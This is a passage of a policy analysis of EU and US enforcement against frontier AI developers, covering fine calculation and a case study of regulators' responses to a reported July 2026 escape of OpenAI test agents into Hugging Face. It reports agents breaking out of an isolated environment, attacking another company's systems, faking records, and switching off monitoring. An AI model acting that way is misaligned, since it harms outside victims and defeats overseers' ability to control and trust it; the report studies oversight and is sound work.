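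The provider and its outside advisers get different access to the file. The provider receives the documents mentioned in the preliminary findings, with business secrets redacted. Outside lawyers, economists and technical experts whom it names in advance can read the rest without redactions, apart from confidential material and internal documents of the Commission and other authorities. They may not show these documents to the provider's staff. If they take a job with the provider or a competitor within three years of the investigation, they must tell the Commission.

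Restricting some evidence to the provider's outside experts protects competitors' secrets, but the engineers who could best answer a technical accusation may never see all the evidence for it. The outside experts have one week to ask for a version they can share with their client. People who volunteer documents agree that the provider's side may see them, so a whistleblower should remove identifying details before sending anything. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document if disclosing it would cause serious harm.

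The Commission's only deadline for the decision is the limitation period, which normally expires five to ten years after the breach ends. In its Digital Services Act case against Meta, for example, the Commission opened its investigation in April 2024 and took more than two and a half years to issue preliminary findings about scam advertisements, on 3 December 2026, according to *Meta faces fines as EU accuses it of failing to protect Facebook* (2026). Meta still has to reply. The maximum fine is 6% of annual revenue, which topped $200 billion in 2025, according to WPXI's *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads*, so Meta could owe more than $12 billion.

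If an AI case took as long, the model would probably be obsolete before the developer paid anything, so the Commission needs corrective measures to protect the public in the meantime.

### Setting the amount

Article 101 gives no formula for the amount of a fine. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 04/2022 on the calculation of administrative fines under the GDPR* (2023), written for privacy cases, offer a useful model. National Law Review and JD Supra describe five steps:

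1. Identify the conduct to be punished.
2. Choose a starting amount.
3. Adjust it for aggravating and mitigating circumstances.
4. Check it against the legal maximum.
5. Ask whether the result is effective, dissuasive and proportionate, and change it if not.

The starting amount is up to 10% of the legal maximum for a minor infringement, 10% to 20% for a medium one and 20% to 100% for a serious one, according to the Board's method as summarised in Orrick's *EDPB Releases New Guidelines on the Calculation of Administrative Fines* (2022). For the developer in the example, whose maximum is $600 million, the starting amount for a serious breach would be between $120 million and $600 million.

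Suppose its executives skipped the promised outside tests to launch a week early, and the Commission starts at 30%, or $180 million. The firm had already received a warning about the same duty, so officials add a quarter, which brings the fine to $225 million, still below the maximum. But launching early gained the firm up to $77 million, and the breach had a one in four chance of being detected, so a dissuasive fine has to exceed $308 million. The last step therefore adds more than $80 million, because the firm could still have expected to profit from the breach if the fine were only $225 million.

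The method's weak point is its range for serious infringements, which is so wide that one official could choose a starting amount five times higher than another's. A firm can roughly predict what it will pay from the nuclear regulator's published base amounts. The AI Office could copy the method's steps but publish narrower ranges, with examples.

A regulator should also be prepared to punish a false answer as severely as the breach it conceals. Lawfare gives a lower maximum fine, 1% of turnover, for failing to answer an information request or refusing access to a model, but the text of Article 101 contains no such limit.

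### What happens to fines on technology firms

Large fines often shrink in court. These are some of the best-known EU competition cases:

| Case | Original fine | After review by the courts |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, non-compliance (2008) | €899 million | €860 million (2012) |
| Intel, rebates (2009) | €1.06 billion | Annulled (2022); new fine of €376 million (2023), cut to €237 million (2025) |
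| Google, shopping results (2017) | €2.42 billion | Upheld (2024) |
| Qualcomm, payments to Apple (2018) | €997 million | Annulled (2022) |
| Google, Android (2018) | €4.34 billion | €4.13 billion (2022) |
| Google, search advertising (2019) | €1.49 billion | Annulled (2024) |

In these six cases, the Commission imposed fines of about €11.2 billion, and the rulings listed left about €7.6 billion (68%) in place. The percentage is only a rough guide because these are prominent cases, not a representative sample. Courts upheld most or all of three fines and threw out the other three, which suggests that a regulator should worry more about losing a case outright than about a small reduction.

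Evidence that fines change behaviour is weaker. Nine years after the Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service, it fined the company again, under a different law, for favouring its own services in search results. Google might have behaved worse without the first fine, but nobody can observe that. Facebook's share price rose in July 2019 when news broke that it would pay $5 billion, about 9% of its previous year's revenue, to settle its American privacy case, apparently because investors had expected something worse.

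An AI regulator can learn the most from the annulled fines, because the Commission could have avoided some of the problems. In Qualcomm's case, the Commission failed to keep proper records of meetings with other companies, which harmed Qualcomm's defence. The court also faulted the Commission's analysis of whether Qualcomm's payments restricted competition, as it did with Intel's rebates. In the search advertising case, the Commission hadn't considered all the relevant circumstances when it assessed how long the contracts lasted and how much of the market they covered. An AI case that depends on whether a risk assessment was adequate would invite similar challenges. This is another reason for the AI Office to start with a simpler case, such as a false answer to an information request.

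## How regulators responded to the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No human had told them to attack it. Authorities in Europe and the United States responded to the same event with private talks, a warning letter, formal questions and a lawsuit, so we can compare these tools more directly than usual. No court has yet ruled on whether OpenAI broke any law.

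### The intrusion and what OpenAI changed

OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had released one, GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the other, which it described as more capable. For the test, it switched off the filters that normally stop its models from pursuing dangerous hacking, and relied on an environment that should have had no internet connection.

The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. METR, a research organisation, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and told the FBI before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible, as the Iowa Attorney General (2026) later pointed out in a letter to OpenAI. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and announced it the next day.

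OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and promised more isolated test environments and faster intervention when agents misbehave, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that the company also published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the organisations affected. In August, Axios reported that OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks.

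These changes did not solve the problem. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring, according to the Associated Press.

### The European Commission: talks, then questions

OpenAI briefed the European Commission privately before it announced the intrusion. The Commission had no power to enforce the AI Act's rules on models until 2 August, so at first it could only hold discussions. On 24 August it sent its first formal information requests, which covered the safety practices of several developers.

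On 9 October, technology commissioner Virkkunen told the AI Act's scientific panel that one topic was security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, *'AI must remain under human direction'*, 2026). The same day, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after the attacks. Anthropic was included because one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

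Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. The October reports may describe the August requests or separate ones. In November, Virkkunen mentioned only two rounds of requests, a general one in August and a specific one on 6 November.

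The Commission was more precise in November, when it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, what kinds had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them and how the companies had changed their practices, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. Virkkunen confirmed to ECO that both companies had also been reporting incidents.

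The Commission may soon go further and open proceedings against both companies. On 4 December, Newpost's *Bloomberg* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to do so as early as that month, and Cyprus News Agency's *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI* (2026) carried the same news. Both articles rely on that one report, and the Commission could still change its plan.

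### Fifteen states and the Federal Trade Commission

On 3 August, 13 days after OpenAI's announcement, the attorneys general of 15 states wrote to its chief executive, Sam Altman. None of these states has a frontier AI law. The attorneys general cited general consumer-protection and data-privacy laws that OpenAI "may have violated", and relied on what the press and the two companies had published.

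They made three demands:

- OpenAI should preserve 11 categories of material, including records of earlier intrusions and of staff asking for more safeguards.
- It should protect employees who report unlawful or harmful activity.
- It should immediately stop internal tests that prompt its models to attempt advanced cyberattacks, until it can show that it runs them safely.

The coalition's letter told OpenAI to keep its documents and warned that a court could penalise the company for destroying them. It did not ask OpenAI to hand any over, although the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* presented it as a demand for transparency.

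Relying on press coverage, the attorneys general wrote that the agents attacked Hugging Face to steal an answer key and cheat on their test. Three weeks later, METR concluded that the agents seemed to have acted mainly to understand how the test was scored. METR's explanation doesn't excuse the attack, but a regulator that builds a case on the first explanation could lose credibility when a better one appears.

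The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer law, is investigating the whole AI industry. According to Myrow (2026), *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, the investigation began after the intrusion. Axios reported in September that it was already under way when OpenAI disclosed the intrusion (*FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety*). Myrow warns that such investigations can take years.

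### California: from subpoena to lawsuit

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legally binding demand for evidence, later that month. Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* reported that Bonta announced the subpoena on 1 October, which is probably why some reports date it to October. He sued on 16 November.

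The California Attorney General's central argument is that the attack was foreseeable. The state alleges that OpenAI knew its models could behave deceptively and destructively, but removed their safeguards for testing while assuring the public that it kept tests under strict control. In the weeks before the attack, OpenAI allegedly missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other organisations' computers. The state also alleges that a group of agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

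These are allegations, and the state makes them "based on information and belief", which means that it doesn't claim direct knowledge of every fact.

#### The 80 incidents

The complaint, Bonta and his office each describe the best-known figure in the case differently. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In a statement quoted by CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". His office described it as one of at least 80 "cyber incidents".

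These descriptions aren't equivalent, because an agent that ignores an instruction and opens the wrong file on OpenAI's own server may count as a loss of control but hasn't attacked anybody. IBTimes UK notes that the 80 are cases OpenAI reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. According to Myrow, OpenAI says it has found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack.

#### Did OpenAI obstruct the investigation?

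The state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling by answering its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of "a few dozen external communications" (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). OpenAI denies this and says it has briefed Bonta's office several times.

Both accounts could be true, because a company can give long briefings without answering the questions in a subpoena. A court could largely settle the dispute by comparing the state's questions with OpenAI's answers. If the state asked for a list of incidents and OpenAI gave only the total, the briefings are a poor defence.

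#### Was OpenAI singled out?

OpenAI has replied that the lawsuit singles it out. California has sued no other company over these incidents, but regulators are scrutinizing other companies too. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that Bonta said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic. The Commission has questioned both companies, and the FTC's inquiry covers the industry.

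There may be good reasons to sue OpenAI first, such as the scale of the attack, the fact that the victim discovered it and the alleged obstruction. But Bonta could answer the criticism better by explaining how OpenAI's conduct differs from Anthropic's. Otherwise, OpenAI's rivals can't tell whether they avoided a lawsuit by behaving better or will be sued next.

Days before California sued OpenAI, the campaign group Public Citizen and other non-profits sued the company along with Anthropic, Google and SpaceX, and asked for a halt to further AI development, according to Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*.

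### Does the AI Act cover a model in testing?

The case is legally difficult for the Commission because the agents escaped during a test. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such escapes, and Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the case as a test of that question.

The companies have a strong argument, based on the text of the AI Act, that the Act did not cover OpenAI's unreleased model in July, however dangerous the model was. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development of a model before the provider places it on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research or prototyping before release.

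A Commission official has said that the rules apply once a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market. The Act offers some support for this view, because its exclusion doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", and the agents were in the real world when they reached Hugging Face. But the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, to gather data, and an accidental escape doesn't fit that definition well.

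The Commission has a better argument based on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released. Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from the development, sale or use of their most advanced models. If OpenAI tested a released model without adequate isolation, the Commission could argue that OpenAI failed to control a risk from that model's development. OpenAI could reply that it tested an experimental version that was never on the market. California's complaint describes the models that way.

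The Commission faces two further obstacles. The first is that Article 55 concerns systemic risks at EU level, and Hugging Face is an American company, though one with many European users. The Commission has asked which incidents occurred in Europe, and the answer may determine how far its authority reaches. The second is that Article 101, which allows fines, has applied only since 2 August 2026. OpenAI would surely argue that the Commission can't fine it for a failure that began and ended in July, even though the underlying duties had applied for almost a year.

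The Commission would have a stronger case if it focused on conduct after 2 August, such as an incomplete answer to an information request or weak isolation that continued into the autumn. Legislators could close the main gap by ending the testing exemption when a model acts on computers outside the provider's control, while keeping it for ordinary laboratory work.

### Why California relied on general law

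SB 53 did not clearly cover the attack, even though California wrote the law for companies like OpenAI. Nobody was hurt, so OpenAI probably had to report the attack only if the agents had also deceived it. Some of them faked their records, but the state would have to show that this revealed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The state could also have argued that OpenAI broke its own published framework, which violates SB 53 when a large developer does it. The complaint alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies, but those aren't necessarily part of the published framework. The state would need to find a specific promise in the framework that covered this kind of test.

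Even a clear violation of SB 53 would have brought only a civil penalty. The laws that California used instead have much lower penalties but stronger remedies:

| | SB 53 | Unfair competition and public nuisance |
|---|---|---|
| What the state must prove | A breach of a specific duty | Unlawful, unfair or misleading conduct, or an unreasonable danger to many people |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | $2,500 per violation from each defendant, under unfair competition law |
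| Can a court order safer testing? | The statute provides no such order | Yes |

Penalties counted per incident would be trivial even with two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, so the order to change OpenAI's testing is the valuable part of the case.

The unfair competition claim seems the stronger one, because it rests partly on OpenAI's public statements. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state accuses the company in its complaint of misleading consumers and the public. If OpenAI said it monitored its tests constantly, and its logs show that nobody was watching, the state doesn't have to prove how dangerous the models were.

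The outcome of a public nuisance claim is harder to predict. California must show that the danger affects a considerable number of people and outweighs the social value of the tests. California courts have disagreed about new uses of this law. In 2017, an appeals court largely upheld a ruling that three companies had created a nuisance by promoting lead paint, but in 2021 an Orange County judge rejected a similar claim by local governments against opioid manufacturers. OpenAI has a reasonable argument that testing a model's hacking ability protects the public, because people can't guard against an ability until someone has measured it. The state's best answer is that it objects only to how OpenAI ran the tests.

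OpenAI has called for California to strengthen SB 53, which gives legislators an opportunity to amend it, though it doesn't show that OpenAI obeyed the existing laws. The most useful change would be to require developers to report any case in which a model gains unauthorised access to another organisation's computers, even if nobody is injured. California could also let its Attorney General seek a court order under SB 53, so that the state wouldn't have to rely on nuisance law.

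### How serious was it?

The incident was serious, mainly because of the harm it could have caused. OpenAI had removed one barrier on purpose, the second failed when the agents reached the internet, and the company's monitoring didn't stop them during the two-and-a-half-day attack. Only the agents' choice of target kept them from attacking a hospital. Under the barrier test that American nuclear regulators use, the incident would rank at or near the top of the scale, even though the known damage was modest.

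OpenAI's conduct is harder to grade because the important facts are in dispute. The failure was careless if engineers had never seen an agent escape, but reckless if, as California alleges, managers knew of earlier escapes and continued testing without checking the isolation. The messages and test reports from June and early July should be better evidence of what engineers and managers knew than anything OpenAI has written since.

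Under the nuclear regulator's steps, OpenAI would get no credit for finding the problem, because Hugging Face found it. It deserves some credit for publishing a detailed report and for searching its records for other cases. It is doubtful that its correction was prompt and comprehensive, given that its agents could still switch off monitoring in the autumn.

A serious incident isn't proof of a breach. In Europe, the most serious part of the case may fall under the testing exemption, while a late or incomplete answer to an information request would be a clear but less dramatic breach.

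### Was an emergency order justified?

The attack was over before the authorities knew who was behind it, so no order could have stopped it. On 21 July, the question was whether OpenAI might run another test with the same faulty isolation.

Suppose officials saw a 50% chance that the isolation of OpenAI's test environment was still faulty, and talks with the company would have taken three weeks. Suppose also that halting tests run without safety filters for those three weeks would have cost OpenAI $10 million if the isolation was now sound. Under the rule for urgent cases, acting before the talks was worthwhile if testing in a faulty environment would do more than about $3.3 million of harm a week. One intrusion a month that cost its victims $15 million would exceed that threshold.

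That makes a narrow order reasonable, but officials should first have given OpenAI a day to say whether any such tests were still running and who outside the testing team had checked the isolation. If OpenAI couldn't answer, that alone would have justified an order. But the company had restricted access to the unreleased model, so it may already have stopped the tests, in which case an order would have added little except a penalty for restarting too early.

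In practice, no authority could have quickly ordered OpenAI to stop the tests. The Commission's powers hadn't begun, and its interim measures require a prima facie finding of infringement, which the testing exemption makes difficult. California would have needed a judge to issue the order. The 15 attorneys general came closest by asking OpenAI to stop the tests, but it was free to refuse.

The Commission should return to this question before it opens any proceedings, because its implementing regulation allows interim measures, the Commission's fastest tool, only before that point. If officials believe that either company's tests are still unsafe, they should decide on an interim measure before opening any case in December.

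### What each response gained and lost

| Response | Date | Days after OpenAI's announcement | Could OpenAI ignore it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter from 15 states | 3 August | 13 | Yes, but destroying evidence was risky |
| Commission's general requests | 24 August | 34 | Probably not |
| California's subpoena | September | 42 to 71 | No, though it could object in court |
| Commission's specific questions | 6 November | 108 | Probably not, if sent as a formal request |
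| California's lawsuit | 16 November | 118 | No |

The 15 states began with the most useful step, a letter that took almost no effort and made it risky for OpenAI to delete evidence that every other authority would later need. Its main weakness is that the attorneys general promised "decisive action" but, as a group, haven't publicly taken any. In November, Myrow still said only that their demand "may go somewhere". If nothing follows, the next developer will take such a letter less seriously.

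The Commission got early information by talking to OpenAI, which might not have briefed officials who were about to sue it. But waiting 108 days to ask how many incidents there had been is hard to defend. The Commission's small staff explains why its analysis was slow, but this question needed no technical expertise and could have gone into the August requests. That would have given the Commission time to check the answers before deciding whether to open proceedings.

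The FTC is examining the whole industry, which avoids the complaint that it is targeting one company and may reveal whether OpenAI's problems are unusual. But a broad inquiry takes longer, and the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice, so the inquiry is more likely to shape future rules than to make OpenAI's next test safer.

California's lawsuit could do the most good. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that a judge could order better monitoring, and that discovery, when each side must hand over evidence, could produce a fuller account of what happened. The complaint has already made the figure of 80 public. But a settlement could end the case before trial and keep much of the evidence private, so Bonta should refuse any settlement that doesn't include a published statement of facts.

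The lawsuit also has drawbacks. OpenAI's engineers will now talk to the state through lawyers, and a court order could take years. Other developers may hesitate to disclose their own losses of control after seeing the number OpenAI disclosed featured so prominently in a lawsuit. The state could make them less hesitant by asking the judge for lower penalties for incidents that OpenAI found and reported itself.

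California sued OpenAI about seven weeks after the subpoena. Whether it escalated too fast depends on whether OpenAI stonewalled, as alleged. If OpenAI was cooperating, the state has punished it for doing so. If OpenAI refused to answer, the state was right to escalate, though it could first have asked a court to enforce the subpoena, which would have been narrower and probably quicker than a lawsuit over the company's whole testing programme.

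California Attorney General Rob Bonta's 2025 agreement with OpenAI offered little help, because it lets a safety committee stop a model's release, and this attack came from a test rather than a release.

### Duplicated demands and conflicting orders

The Commission, California and the FTC are investigating OpenAI, and 15 more states may follow. At least eight states are also suing the company over harm allegedly caused by ChatGPT. Those lawsuits are separate from the investigations but involve some of the same lawyers and executives.

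These authorities need largely the same facts. If an engineer needs two days to document one incident, documenting 80 incidents takes 160 days, and doing so separately for four authorities takes 640. OpenAI can afford the salaries, but the people who understand the incidents are probably the ones who should be fixing the test environments.

Separate questions also produce answers that are hard to compare. The EU asks about "serious incidents", SB 53 requires reports of "critical safety incidents", and California counts losses of control in its complaint. OpenAI could truthfully give each authority a different number, and each might suspect the company of hiding something.

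A common incident file would solve much of this. For each incident, it would record the date, the model, the systems affected, who discovered it and when, and what the company changed. Every authority would receive the same file and could ask its own legal questions. Confidentiality rules may prevent authorities from exchanging evidence directly, but a company can waive them, as firms often do when several competition authorities review the same merger. A developer that refused a waiver would have little reason to complain about duplicated questions.

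Conflicting orders are a bigger risk than duplicated questions. The 15 states asked OpenAI to stop tests that prompt its models to attack computer systems, but Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers to run adversarial tests on their most advanced models. If the states' request became a court order without exceptions, OpenAI might be unable to obey both the order and the Act. The states' request allows tests that the company can show are controlled, and any court order should too.

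A second conflict could arise over monitoring. California wants a judge to make OpenAI monitor its models more closely. An order to record all model activity would clash with the Commission's power to have logging switched off during outside evaluations, unless the order let the outside evaluators keep the records instead.

Virkkunen told ECO that several American states were already investigating, so the Commission knows about their work, but none of the authorities has announced a joint plan. They could make one without a treaty. California could send the Commission a draft of any order it proposes to the judge, and the Commission could send California a draft of any corrective measure before requesting it. Each could then take a few days to check that OpenAI could obey both.
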